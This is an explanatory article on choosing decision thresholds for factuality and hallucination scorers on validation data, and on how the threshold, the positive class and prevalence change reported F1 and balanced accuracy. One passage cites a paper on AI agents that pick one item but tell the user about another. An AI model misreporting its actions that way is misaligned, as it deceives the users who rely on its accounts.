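# Choosing decision thresholds on validation data for binary factuality judgments, and the effect on reported F1 scores

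## From a factuality score to a yes-or-no label

A factuality scorer, often called a factuality metric in papers, is a program that takes a claim, usually with a source text, and returns a number for how well the source or known facts support the claim. Researchers use these scorers to catch false or unfounded statements produced by language models. They evaluate a scorer by comparing its scores with human judgments. Those judgments are mostly either "supported" or "unsupported", so researchers have to choose a threshold, the cut-off that turns a score into one of the two labels. This choice affects the performance figures that papers report, including F1 scores.

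*QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses a toy example to illustrate two kinds of scorer. The document reads "The Knicks beat the Rockets. The fans were excited." and the summary reads "The Knicks beat the Bucks." The first scorer compares the summary with each document sentence and assigns values for contradiction, neutrality and support. The sentence about the Rockets gets 0.90 for contradiction and 0.03 for support, and the sentence about the fans gets 0.90 for neutrality and 0.08 for support. The scorer keeps the highest support value, so the summary gets 0.08, even though that value comes from the sentence that has nothing to do with who won. The second scorer picks "the Bucks" out of the summary, generates the question "Who did the Knicks beat?", gets the answer "the Rockets" from the document, and measures how much the two answers overlap, which gives 0.20. Both scores are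 low and the claim is false, but we can't tell from 0.20 alone whether it is low enough to reject the claim.

### Kinds of scorer

The first scorer in the example is an entailment model, which estimates the probability that one text follows from another. The second is a question-answering checker, which turns the claim into questions and compares the source's answers with the claim's own. A third approach, used in *SelfCheckGPT* (2023), needs no source. It has the language model answer the same prompt several times and measures how well the answers agree, assuming that invented details vary between answers. The fourth is to prompt a language model to judge the claim, either with a grade or with a direct verdict. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) includes both types of prompt for comparing an answer with an expected one, with one allowing only "yes" or "no" and the other requiring a consistency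 rating from 0 to 100.

Most automated checkers now rely on a single model's judgment, according to *GauntletScore* (2026). Some, such as *MiniCheck* (2024), are small models fine-tuned on synthetic examples of supported and unsupported claims. Others are general models that answer any yes-or-no question with a probability.

### What the numbers mean

These scorers measure different things, so a 0.6 from one does not mean the same as a 0.6 from another. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026), an audit of hallucination detection for small on-device models, uses four detectors. The first computes a margin between token probabilities, averaged over the length of the answer. The second measures word overlap between the answer and further samples. The third measures entropy over clusters of samples that mean the same thing, and the fourth measures the share of samples that contradict the answer. Higher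 scores on the first two suggest a factual answer, while higher scores on the last two suggest a hallucination. Some scores also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. The components and rival metrics that Fabbri and colleagues test include an answer-overlap grade from 1 to 5 and the log-likelihood of a text, which is never above zero.

The same model can give the same summary quite different scores depending on how the text is divided. *SUMMAC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a three-sentence summary whose last sentence has no basis in the document. Given the whole document and the whole summary, an entailment model returns a 0.91 probability of entailment. Splitting both texts into sentences and keeping the highest score for each summary sentence gives 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which average 0.67. A threshold of 0.7 would accept the summary under the first procedure and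 reject it under the second.

A score of 0.8 means an 80 percent chance that the claim is right only if the scorer is calibrated, so that about 80 percent of the claims with a score near 0.8 are correct. Expected calibration error measures miscalibration by grouping claims by score and averaging the gap between the score and the share that is correct, with 0 as the ideal. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) reports this error for a large set of scorers, most of them based on agreement between samples. For single claims the error was rarely below 0.1, and for a few scorers it was above 0.6.

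One of those few scores a claim by its PageRank, a measure of how central the claim is in a network that links claims to sampled answers. On biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash, it ranked claims fairly well, scoring a randomly drawn correct claim higher than a randomly drawn incorrect one about 77 percent of the time. Its calibration error was 0.71, probably because PageRank values add up to one over the whole network, so every claim gets a tiny score, while 72 percent of the claims were correct. A threshold of 0.5 would reject nearly every claim, but a much lower one could still separate correct claims from incorrect ones to a useful degree.

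A model trained to return calibrated probabilities can still be miscalibrated on a particular benchmark. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, which its developer trained this way, on benchmarks for ten kinds of failure, including hallucination. Jev ranked cases well, but its median calibration error was 0.168, more than double the study's null value of 0.074, because its average probability did not match the share of failures in each benchmark.

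Some judges score answers by voting. Friel and Sanyal (2023), in *ChainPoll*, ask a language model whether an answer contains hallucinations, typically five times, and use the share of "yes" replies as the score. Five replies allow only six possible scores. They say they use these scores only to rank answers, not as probabilities. When judges grade answers instead, the scores tend to cluster. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), which concerns the general quality of answers rather than factuality, found many ties and ratings concentrated near the top of the scale. According to *MiniCheck*, most specialised fact-checkers return scores at the two extremes of their range.

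Token probabilities give a finer score than a vote or a grade, but they are not always available. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) notes that Claude models have never returned them and that Gemini models stopped with version 3.1 Pro. Anyone using those models as judges has to use a number the model states in its output or count verdicts.

### Why a score has to become a label

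The human labels that a scorer is compared with are binary, but often only because someone has already applied a cut-off to more detailed judgments. In SummEval, one dataset in the benchmark of Laban and colleagues, three annotators rated each summary from 1 to 5. The benchmark counts a summary as consistent only if all three gave it a 5, so a summary with two fives and a four is in the same class as an outright fabrication. For another dataset, FRANK, it is enough that a majority of annotators found no error. Such choices are open to disagreement, and Fabbri and colleagues later reclassified part of a third dataset, Polytope, because they considered summaries marked for omissions or additions to be largely faithful to the source. *MiniCheck* likewise uses "unsupported" both for claims that the document contradicts and for claims that it never touches on.

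Some researchers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting how strongly the factuality scores correlate with the human judgments. Laban and colleagues considered this but decided against it because correlation is an uncommon way to measure a classifier when the labels are binary.

Users need a label for a more practical reason, which is that they have to act on the claim. *GauntletScore* recounts that in September 2026 a US federal appeals court proposed that a person verify the citations and quotations in any filing prepared with generative AI. A lawyer who checks a citation either leaves it in or takes it out. Software that edits answers automatically must also keep or remove each claim. When Bouchard and colleagues dropped the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 0.72 to about 0.90.

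In its usual form the rule is short. Pick a threshold t, label a claim "supported" if its score is above t, and "unsupported" otherwise. (For a scorer where high means hallucinated, the rule runs the other way.)

Choosing the threshold t from data requires labelled examples, which evaluators normally split into a validation set for making choices such as the threshold and a test set held back to measure the result. Laban and colleagues split three of their six datasets this way, putting every other example into the validation set. *Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?* (2026) set each method's threshold on 100 separate validation samples and froze it before the main test.

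### Counting right and wrong labels

Suppose a test set contains 900 supported claims and 100 unsupported ones. A 90 percent share of supported claims is realistic for current models. *GauntletScore* reports that in October 2026, the newest models from four large developers had hallucination rates of 6.5 to 19.2 percent on Vectara's leaderboard for summaries of a given text. At its current threshold, a checker accepts 810 of the 900 supported claims and 50 of the 100 unsupported ones.

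Before calculating anything, the evaluator has to name the positive class, the label that the measures are about. Let it be "supported" for now. The share of examples in the positive class is the prevalence, b, which here is 0.9. Every claim then falls into one of four cells, which together make up the confusion matrix:

| | Supported (900) | Unsupported (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Checker accepts | 810 true positives (TP) | 50 false positives (FP) |
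| Checker rejects | 90 false negatives (FN) | 50 true negatives (TN) |

Precision is the share of accepted claims that deserved it:

TP / (TP + FP) = 810 / 860 = 0.942

Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of supported claims that the checker accepts:

TP / (TP + FN) = 810 / 900 = 0.900

Its counterpart, the false positive rate, is the share of unsupported claims that slip through, 50 / 100 = 0.50.

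F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean. This kind of average stays close to the smaller of the two values, so a checker cannot make up for a dismal recall with perfect precision. In terms of the cells:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 1,620 / (1,620 + 50 + 90) = 1,620 / 1,760 = 0.920

The F1 formula does not include true negatives, so if the test set had another 5,000 unsupported claims and the checker rejected them all, F1 would still be 0.920.

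Now make "unsupported" the positive class, which is natural enough for someone hunting for hallucinations. The checker's decisions stay exactly as they were, but the cells change names and b falls to 0.1. The 50 unsupported claims that the checker rejects become the true positives, the 90 supported claims that it wrongly rejects become the false positives, and the 50 unsupported claims that it lets through become the false negatives. Precision is 50 / 140 = 0.357 and recall is 50 / 100 = 0.50. The new F1 is less than half the old one:

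F1 = 100 / (100 + 90 + 50) = 100 / 240 = 0.417

Precision that low does occur in practice. *MAM-AI* (2026), on a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, reports using a hallucination detector that returns only PASS or FAIL. The detector missed very few hallucinations, but its precision was between 0.36 and 0.57 because it also flagged refusals and incomplete answers. The evaluators therefore had a second model recheck every FAIL.

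An F1 score is nearly meaningless unless the positive class is stated, because papers differ on which class they use. Laban and colleagues count consistent summaries as positives, while Friel and Sanyal count hallucinations.

Balanced accuracy avoids this particular ambiguity. It is the average of two shares, that of the positives and that of the negatives which the checker labels correctly:

½ × (TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)) = ½ × (0.90 + 0.50) = 0.70

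Swapping the classes only swaps the two terms in balanced accuracy, so its value stays the same. Ordinary accuracy, the share of all 1,000 claims that the checker labels correctly, would be 0.86, which is higher largely because most of the claims are supported. Accepting every claim would score 0.90 on ordinary accuracy but 0.50 on balanced accuracy. Laban and colleagues chose balanced accuracy for this reason, since the share of positives in their six datasets runs from 6.6 to 90.6 percent. Much of the later work on factuality scorers followed them, so many published results are in balanced accuracy rather than F1. Converting between the two requires the underlying counts. In this example, the same 1,000 decisions give a balanced accuracy of 0.70 and an F1 of either 0.920 or 0.417, depending on which class is treated as positive.

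All three metrics also depend on the threshold t. Suppose that at a higher threshold the checker accepts only 720 of the supported claims and 20 of the unsupported ones. F1 for "supported" drops from 0.920 to 1,440 / 1,640 = 0.878, while F1 for "unsupported" rises from 0.417 to 160 / 360 = 0.444 and balanced accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.80. The scorer still gives every claim the same score as before, so a published F1 reflects the choice of threshold as well as the scorer.

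## How a threshold is picked on validation data

Evaluators usually find the threshold by trial. They try many values on the validation set, keep the one with the best result, and use it unchanged on the test set. The full procedure is:

1. Run the scorer on every validation example and put each score next to its human label.
2. Sort the examples from the highest score to the lowest.
3. Place a candidate threshold in every gap between neighbouring scores, plus one below the lowest score, which accepts everything.
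4. At each candidate, count the true and false positives and negatives and compute the chosen measure, such as F1.
5. Keep the candidate with the best value.
6. Freeze it, apply it to the test scores, and report the result.

One candidate threshold in each gap between adjacent validation scores is enough, since moving the threshold within a gap changes none of the predicted labels. The search takes very little computation because the scorer runs only once on each example and the rest is counting.

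### Ten examples worked through

Take ten validation claims, five supported (1) and five unsupported (0). From the highest score to the lowest, their labels are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. Suppose the scores are 0.98, 0.96, 0.93, 0.91, 0.88, 0.83, 0.74, 0.65, 0.31 and 0.12. With "supported" as the positive class and each threshold halfway between two scores, the ten cuts are:

| Claims accepted | Threshold | Last claim accepted | TP | FP | FN | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
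|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.970 | supported | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0.333 | 0.60 |
| Top 2 | 0.945 | supported | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0.571 | 0.70 |
| Top 3 | 0.920 | unsupported | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.500 | 0.60 |
| Top 4 | 0.895 | supported | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.667 | 0.70 |
| Top 5 | 0.855 | supported | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.800 | 0.80 |
| Top 6 | 0.785 | unsupported | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.727 | 0.70 |
| Top 7 | 0.695 | unsupported | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.60 |
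| Top 8 | 0.480 | supported | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0.769 | 0.70 |
| Top 9 | 0.215 | unsupported | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0.714 | 0.60 |
| All 10 | 0 | unsupported | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.50 |

F1 peaks at 0.80 when the checker accepts the top five claims, so the evaluator would set the threshold at 0.855. Accepting the top eight gives the second-highest F1, 0.769, because it adds the last supported claim but also two more false positives. Balanced accuracy also peaks at the top five, but the top eight and the top two tie at 0.70.

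The F1 column rises and falls in a regular way. If the checker accepts k claims, then TP + FP = k, and TP + FN is always 5, so the formula shortens to

F1 = 2TP / (k + 5)

Accepting one more supported claim adds 2 to the numerator of F1 and 1 to the denominator, so F1 rises. Accepting an unsupported claim adds 1 to the denominator only, so F1 falls. The best cut therefore always comes at the end of a run of supported claims. Here, the only candidates are the top two, the top five and the top eight claims.

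### Ties, grids and coarse scores

Any threshold between 0.83 and 0.88 gives the ten validation claims the same labels, so F1 stays at 0.80. The exact value can still matter on the test set, where a new claim with a score of 0.85 passes at a threshold of 0.84 and fails at 0.87. Two thresholds that give different labels can also tie for the best F1, and the program then breaks the tie by some rule, whether or not anyone chose that rule on purpose.

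When two thresholds tie, Shao, Ling and colleagues (2026) take the higher one for *BioPRM*, their model for finding errors in written laboratory procedures. *Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?* uses several tie-breakers. Each of its examples pairs a true statement about a video with a false version of it, and the search maximises the share of pairs in which the detector accepts the true statement and rejects the false one. If thresholds tie on that share, the search compares the lower of the detector's accuracies on true and false statements, then the average of the two accuracies, then the distance from a midpoint between typical true and false scores. If they are still tied, it takes the lower threshold. BioPRM's higher threshold and the video detectors' lower one both lead to more text being accepted as correct, because BioPRM's scores rise with the likelihood of an error while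 the video detectors' scores rise with support.

Many programs skip the sorting and try each threshold on a fixed grid. A typical example from outside factuality research is *Adam-Smith at SemEval-2023 Task 4* (Schroter, Dementieva and Groh, 2023), a contest entry that labels the human values behind an argument. It tries thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 on 300 held-out examples. The loop updates the stored threshold whenever F1 matches or exceeds the best so far, so if several thresholds tie for the best F1, it keeps the highest one.

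The spacing of a grid can change the result. On the ten claims above, the highest F1 requires a threshold between 0.83 and 0.88, but a grid with steps of 0.1 has no value in that range. A threshold of 0.9 accepts four claims, and 0.8 accepts six. The best F1 on this grid is 0.769, which comes from accepting the top eight claims at a threshold of 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6. The tie rule then picks one of these three thresholds, which determines whether a test claim that scores 0.55 is accepted.

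An evenly spaced grid works poorly when most of a scorer's scores fall near the two ends of the range, as they do for many specialised fact-checkers. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) sets out an uneven grid for a fact-checking system whose last stage can overrule an earlier verdict. For three of the system's thresholds, the candidates are 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.98. The system has five thresholds and one on-off switch to tune together, so even these short lists of candidates make 1,152 combinations. A grid from 0 to 1 also does not work for scores outside that range, such as log-likelihoods. Taking the candidates from the observed scores, as *Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?* does, avoids both problems. The four detectors in that paper ended up with thresholds of about 0.26, 0.53, 0.76 and 0.80.

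Coarse scores produce ties, and a finer grid of thresholds cannot separate tied claims. Suppose a grader puts the ten claims in the same order but uses only whole grades from 1 to 5, giving a 5 to the top four, a 4 to the next two, a 3 to the next two, a 2 to the ninth and a 1 to the last. The fifth and sixth claims share a grade, so no threshold can accept one and reject the other. The remaining thresholds accept four, six, eight, nine or all ten claims, and the best F1 drops from 0.80 to 0.769.

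Real detectors also produce tied scores. FIFA breaks a caption into separate facts and checks each against the video. In *Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?*, it gave the true and the false statement the same score in 27.9 percent of the 800 test pairs. No threshold can classify both statements in such a pair correctly. Two detectors that compare numerical representations of text and video never produced a tie, but they ranked the pairs less accurately than FIFA did, so finer scores are not necessarily more accurate.

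Before searching for a threshold, the evaluator needs to check the direction of the score. If a higher number means less factual, the evaluator has to reverse the comparison or flip the sign of every score. A score's name doesn't reliably show its direction. *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* (2025), for example, uses a "hallucination score" for which a lower value means that hallucination is more likely. Getting the direction wrong produces no error message. If the ten scores were reversed, the search would find that accepting everything gives the best F1, 0.667, which could pass for the result of a weak but working scorer. Balanced accuracy would reveal the mistake because it would never rise above 0.50.

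### How the practice became standard in factuality work

Papers on factuality scorers often cite SummaC (Laban et al.) for their version of this procedure. SummaC combined six datasets that had come with three kinds of measure. The CoGenSumm paper tested whether a scorer ranks a consistent summary above an inconsistent summary of the same document, which requires pairs of summaries that several of the other datasets lack. The papers for three more datasets reported correlations with human judgments. Correlations can use graded ratings directly but are an unusual way to measure a classifier. The FactCC paper reported F1 and balanced accuracy.

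Laban and colleagues turned all six datasets into yes-or-no tasks and chose balanced accuracy because the shares of consistent summaries were uneven and because the metric is simple and easy to interpret. F1 depends on those shares. Accepting every summary would give an F1 of about 0.95 on SummEval, where 90.6 percent of the summaries are consistent, and about 0.12 on Polytope, where 6.6 percent are. An average F1 across the six datasets would therefore reflect both the scorer's quality and the datasets' make-up.

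Balanced accuracy, unlike correlation, is computed from predicted labels, so most scorers need a threshold to turn their scores into labels. Laban and colleagues chose the threshold on validation data and allowed a different one for each dataset. A scorer's overall result is the unweighted average of its balanced accuracies on the six datasets, so it can depend on six thresholds. Their best model reached 74.4 percent, compared with 69.4 percent for QuestEval, the strongest earlier method. They also reported AUROC, which needs no threshold, as a secondary measure.

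Later papers adopted the protocol, often describing it in a sentence or two. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2024) "choose the best threshold from the validation set following SummaC" and report balanced accuracy on the test set. Their method, *FIZZ*, splits a summary into small facts and scores each one. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2023) also set a threshold for each model on the validation data, citing Laban and colleagues for the practice. Their method, *AMRFACT*, trains a scorer on summaries with deliberately inserted errors. Both papers use AggreFact, a benchmark that pools nine datasets, and report separate results for summaries of news articles from CNN/Daily Mail and from XSum.

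Short descriptions like these make results hard to compare. The two papers report identical balanced accuracies for four scorers (QuestEval, QAFactEval and the two SummaC models) but not for a fifth, AlignScore. Yang and colleagues give AlignScore 62.5 percent on CNN/Daily Mail and 69.6 percent on XSum, while Qiu and colleagues give it 67.0 and 60.3 percent, so the collection with the higher score differs between the papers. Qiu and colleagues say they used a separate threshold for each collection. The caption of the results table in *FIZZ* includes the words "using a single threshold", which could mean one threshold for both collections or one for each. Different thresholds could explain the reversal, but so could different versions of AlignScore. The matching figures for the other four scorers suggest that the caption may just be loosely worded.

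### The choices that papers often leave unstated

"The best threshold" is ambiguous unless the evaluator names the measure it is best for. On the earlier test set of 900 supported and 100 unsupported claims, the lower threshold gives a better F1 for "supported", while the higher one gives a better F1 for "unsupported" and better balanced accuracy. Laban and colleagues describe selecting a threshold without naming the measure that it maximises. Balanced accuracy is a natural guess because they report it, but someone repeating their work could not be sure.

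F1 can be computed in more than one way when there are several classes. Schroter and colleagues average precision and recall separately over their 20 labels, then compute F1 from the two averages. They point out that standard software usually computes F1 for each label and then averages the results, which gives a slightly different number and could favour a different threshold.

A paper may choose a threshold that maximises one measure but report another. For example, a table of balanced accuracies may include a scorer whose threshold maximises F1 alongside scorers tuned for balanced accuracy. The first scorer is then at a disadvantage unrelated to how well it separates supported from unsupported claims. Readers can allow for this only if the paper names both measures.

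Which class counts as positive matters as much when choosing a threshold by F1 as when reading a published F1. A reader could easily mistake the positive class in *AutoSchemaKG* (2025), which reports balanced accuracy and F1 on FELM, a benchmark of model answers divided into segments. Its F1 is for detecting false segments, but its formulas define precision as TN / (TN + FN), so the false segments that the model catches are true negatives. Someone who applied the usual F1 formula to the same counts would get the F1 for correct segments instead.

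*EAVer* (2026), a paper on checking the claims in long answers, uses macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "supported" and "unsupported", to avoid having to pick one class. The stated reason is that supported claims dominate its validation set. On the 1,000 claims above, macro-F1 is slightly better at the lower threshold (0.669 versus 0.661), while balanced accuracy is clearly better at the higher one. Macro-F1 can therefore lead to a different threshold from balanced accuracy, even though it treats the two classes alike.

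The last choice is which data each threshold covers. Laban and colleagues allow a separate threshold for each dataset. *Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?* uses one threshold per detector across all tasks and hallucination types. In between, a threshold may cover a group of datasets or the output of certain generating models. Qiu and colleagues, for example, tuned and tested only on summaries from fairly recent systems such as BART and PEGASUS, leaving out AggreFact's summaries from older systems. *The Warrant Gap* selects one combination of settings for each dataset, using the pooled output of three language models on a 30 percent validation split, and then keeps that combination fixed.

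It also helps to know what else was chosen using the validation data. Qiu and colleagues filter their training examples with two other cut-offs, which they chose to maximize balanced accuracy on AggreFact's validation split, and they use the same kind of data to set their decision threshold. *Phantom Merge* (2026), on AI agents that select one item but tell the user about another, reports a similar overlap. The 288 examples used to choose one detector's threshold had also been used to set the weights that combine its signals, so the paper does not count them as an independent validation set.

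### What recent papers that maximise F1 disclose

*HIVE* (Zhao, Yu and Zhao, 2026) covers most of these choices. It detects hallucinations in diffusion language models, which write an answer by refining it over many steps. HIVE treats "hallucinated" as the positive class, picks the threshold that maximises F1 on validation data, and applies it unchanged to the test data. It trains a separate system for each of six combinations of language model and question set. Each combination also has its own validation split, of 876 to 8,897 answers, so each threshold applies to one model on one question set.

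The labels, however, come from another language model, with some automatic corrections. They matched human labels on 92.5 percent of a balanced sample of 120 answers. The thresholds therefore fit what that model labels as hallucination, including its errors.

Zhao and colleagues also report balanced accuracy at the thresholds chosen for F1, and some results look worse by that measure. One baseline, perplexity, flags an answer if the model assigned its words a low probability. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, it reached an F1 of 87.2 percent for answers by the model Dream. Its balanced accuracy was 50.5 percent, hardly better than chance, and it accepted only 1.4 percent of the answers that were not hallucinated. About 77.5 percent of Dream's answers in that setting were hallucinated, so flagging every answer would have given nearly the same F1, which a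 reader could not tell from the F1 alone.

Shao and colleagues describe the search more explicitly. They chose one threshold for flagging single steps of a laboratory procedure and another for flagging whole procedures. They picked each to maximise F1 for the "error" class on the validation set, using the tie rule described above, and fixed both before testing. They set no limit on the false positive rate. On the test set, F1 was 76.9 percent for steps and 84.1 percent for whole procedures, with false positive rates of 1.6 and 9.4 percent. They also used the validation set to choose which version of the model to test, using a measure that needs no threshold.

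Most of the general-purpose models compared with BioPRM gave verdicts without usable scores, so they had no threshold to tune. The best of these, Qwen3.8-flash-next, had an F1 of 57.7 percent for steps. BioPRM's training for the task may well account for most of the gap, but only BioPRM had a threshold fitted to the measure in the table. Other researchers also tune the methods they compare against. *InterpDetect* (2025) compares its own detector with the evaluation tools RAGAS and TruLens, and picks the threshold between 0 and 1 that gives each of those tools its highest F1.

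*HALT-RAG* (2025) maximises F1 only among thresholds that keep precision above a minimum, which is 0.70 in its main results. In the ten-claim example, that minimum would make no difference, because precision is 0.80 at the top five. A minimum of 0.90 would leave only the top one and the top two as options, and F1 would fall to 0.571. The paper's published thresholds are 0.377 for summaries, 0.395 for question answering and 0.421 for dialogue. Anyone who reused the detector with the customary threshold of 0.5 would get different labels from those behind its reported F1 of 0.979 for question answering.

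That F1 comes from five-fold cross-validation, in which the developers split the data into five parts and score each part with a model trained on the other four. No model therefore scores its own training examples. But if the developers chose the threshold on the same predictions that they report, they still tuned it on the labels used to test it.

The four confusion matrix counts may be the most useful thing to disclose. For one detector at a threshold of 0.05, *Phantom Merge* reports 155 true positives, 98 false positives, 1 false negative and 20 true negatives, and an F1 of 75.8 percent. Readers can calculate from these counts that balanced accuracy was about 58 percent and that F1 for the negative class was about 29 percent.

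## Where maximising F1 puts the threshold

When "supported" is the positive class, the threshold that maximises F1 usually accepts some claims that are more likely to be unsupported than supported. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) shows that, for calibrated scores, this threshold is exactly half the best F1 that the scorer can reach, so a weaker scorer gets a lower threshold.

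### The half-of-F1 rule

With a calibrated scorer, as explained earlier, a share s of the claims with score s belongs to the positive class. ("Supported" is the positive class in this section unless stated otherwise.)

The rule follows from what happens to F1 when a checker accepts one more claim. Suppose it has accepted k claims, TP of which are supported, and the dataset contains P supported claims in all. Then, as in the ten-claim example,

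F1 = 2TP / (k + P)

1. Take the next claim down the sorted list, which has a probability s of being supported.
2. Accepting it adds 1 to the denominator whether or not it is supported.
3. It adds 2 to the numerator if the claim is supported and nothing if it isn't, which is 2s on average.
4. Adding 2s to the top of a fraction and 1 to the bottom raises the fraction only if 2s is larger than the fraction already was. (A new exam mark raises a student's average under the same condition.)
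5. So accepting the claim raises F1 if s is above F1/2 and lowers it if s is below F1/2.

At the top of the list, s is high and F1 is close to zero, so accepting more claims raises F1. Further down, F1 rises and s falls until s equals half of F1. Accepting any claim after that point lowers F1, so F1 is at its maximum there. If F is that maximum, the best threshold is F/2. Since F can't be more than 1, the threshold can't be more than 0.5, and it reaches 0.5 only for a perfect scorer.

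Lipton and colleagues tested their theory on biomedical articles, which they tagged with terms from a list of 26,853. The best F1 was 0.916 for the tag "Humans", at a threshold of 0.458, and 0.700 for "Adult", at a threshold of 0.350.

The label that maximises F1 for a claim therefore depends on the other claims in the dataset. A claim with a 35 percent chance of being supported passes in a dataset where the best F1 is 0.6, because the threshold is 0.3, but fails in one where the best F1 is 0.8, because the threshold is 0.4. This can happen even when the claim and its source are the same in both datasets.

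The rule also implies a weight for each kind of error. *Optimizing Pseudo-Linear Performance Measures* (Puthiya Parambath, Usunier and Grandvalet, 2015) shows that maximising F1 is equivalent to minimising a weighted total of errors, where a false negative has weight 1 − F/2, a false positive has weight F/2, and F is the best achievable F1. When F is 0.9, rejecting a supported claim counts about 1.2 times as much as accepting an unsupported one. When F is 0.5, it counts three times as much. These weights depend on the scorer's quality, not on the harm either error does to a user. Someone who wants to keep false claims out of a document would probably want a stricter threshold for a weak scorer, but maximising F1 for "supported" gives a more lenient one.

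### Scores that are not probabilities

Lipton and colleagues also prove a general version for any numerical score. It accepts a score s if

b · p(s | supported) / ((1 − b) · p(s | unsupported)) ≥ J

Here p(s | supported) is how common the score s is among supported claims, and b is the prevalence. The left side is therefore the odds that a claim with score s is supported. J is the Jaccard index, TP / (TP + FP + FN), at the best threshold, and it equals F / (2 − F). The formula is the same rule expressed in odds. For example, if F is 0.8, J is 2/3, and odds of 2 to 3 are a probability of 40 percent, which is half of F.

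*An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) derives the result by writing F1 as a function of the threshold and setting the derivative to zero. At the maximum, the share of positives among examples that score exactly at the threshold is half of F1, whatever the scale of the scores.

The ten claims from the previous section show the difference between a probability and a raw score. Their best F1 was 0.80, so the checker should stop accepting claims once the chance of being supported falls below half of that, 0.40. Only the last of the three claims after the top five is supported, and one third is below 0.40, so the checker should accept only the top five. The next three claims have raw scores of 0.83, 0.74 and 0.65, so a threshold of 0.40 on the raw scores would have accepted them all. The search put the threshold at 0.855 because the raw scores are much higher than the chance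 that a claim is supported.

*Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves that the search works even with an uncalibrated scorer, as long as the scorer ranks examples correctly, so that a higher score always means a higher probability of being positive. Some threshold on such a score gives the same F1 as the best threshold on the true probabilities. If the ranking is wrong in places, the best rule may be to accept two separate bands of scores and reject the band between them, which no single threshold can do.

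Current hallucination detectors are often too poorly calibrated to apply the half-of-F1 rule to their raw scores. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detectors, reports calibration errors from 0.083 to 0.510. One entailment detector gave 74 percent of its scores between 0.9 and 1, regardless of the true label. Most scores from another detector, SC, fell between 0.05 and 0.20, where the actual hallucination rates were 39 to 69 percent. An evaluator who applied a calculated cut-off of 0.4 to SC's raw scores would flag none of the answers in that range.

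Newer judges do somewhat better. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested five decision models, which return a probability for each of a fixed set of verdicts instead of writing text. Four had average calibration errors between 0.083 and 0.136, and the fifth, gpt-6-luna, had 0.187. All five were overconfident on average. When gpt-6-luna checked answers against a source text, its decisions were right less than half the time at every confidence level from 0.55 to 0.95. The dataset accounted for 58 percent of the variation in overconfidence and the model for 15 percent, so the same raw score can correspond to different probabilities on different datasets.

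### What a scorer with no information gets

If the scores are uninformative, every claim has the same probability b of being supported, whatever its score. Lipton and colleagues show that labelling every claim positive then maximises F1.

If the dataset has n claims, bn of them are supported. Accepting any k claims gives kb true positives on average, so

F1 = 2kb / (k + bn)

Dividing the top and bottom by k gives 2b / (1 + bn/k). As k grows, bn/k shrinks and F1 rises, so the best choice is to accept all n claims. Setting k = n gives

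F1 = 2b / (1 + b)

Accepting every claim gives an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), where p is the proportion of claims that are supported. This is 0.947 when 90 percent of the claims are supported, 0.667 at 50 percent and 0.182 at 10 percent. *RUBRIC* (2026), a paper on imbalanced data, gives the same formula for validation sets and notes that it depends only on prevalence. The formula also holds for a good scorer if its threshold is low enough to accept every claim.

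In the earlier example of 900 supported and 100 unsupported claims, the checker had an F1 of 0.920, lower than the 0.947 from accepting everything. The half-of-F1 rule explains why. Of the 140 claims the checker rejected, 90 (64 percent) were supported. That share is well above 0.46, half the checker's F1, so accepting all 140 raises F1, even though the checker then rejects nothing.

A search for the best F1 normally includes the threshold that accepts everything. The best F1 on the validation data therefore can't be lower than the F1 from accepting everything, even if the scores are random. At a prevalence of 0.9, that minimum is 0.947, so every tuned scorer gets between 0.947 and 1 on the validation data.

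Lipton and colleagues found the same behaviour in their tagging experiment. When the model had learned almost nothing about a rare tag, maximising that tag's F1 pushed its threshold close to zero. The best F1 for "Platypus" was below 0.0005, and its threshold was about 0.0002. The system assigned each of several very rare tags, including "Platypus", to more than a third of test articles.

*FActScore* (2023) prints the baseline next to its results. It splits biographies written by language models into short facts and tests methods for checking each fact. The positive class is "not supported", so the baseline labels every fact unsupported. This table gives F1 in percent for the baseline and some of the methods, all but the last of which use the same small Llama model:

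| Method | InstructGPT biographies | ChatGPT biographies | PerplexityAI biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label every fact unsupported | 71.4 | 58.3 | 30.9 |
| Ask the model, with no source | 61.2 | 52.2 | 31.4 |
| Compare with other samples | 66.0 | 48.4 | not tested |
| Ask the model, with retrieved passages | 78.7 | 61.9 | 51.1 |
| Ask ChatGPT, with retrieved passages | 87.5 | 80.2 | 65.8 |

The sampling method's F1 of 66.0 is below the baseline of 71.4. In the bottom row, ChatGPT's lowest F1, on the PerplexityAI biographies, is 35 points above the baseline, while its highest is only 16 points above. The baselines imply that about 56 percent of the InstructGPT facts were unsupported, compared with only 18 percent of the PerplexityAI facts.

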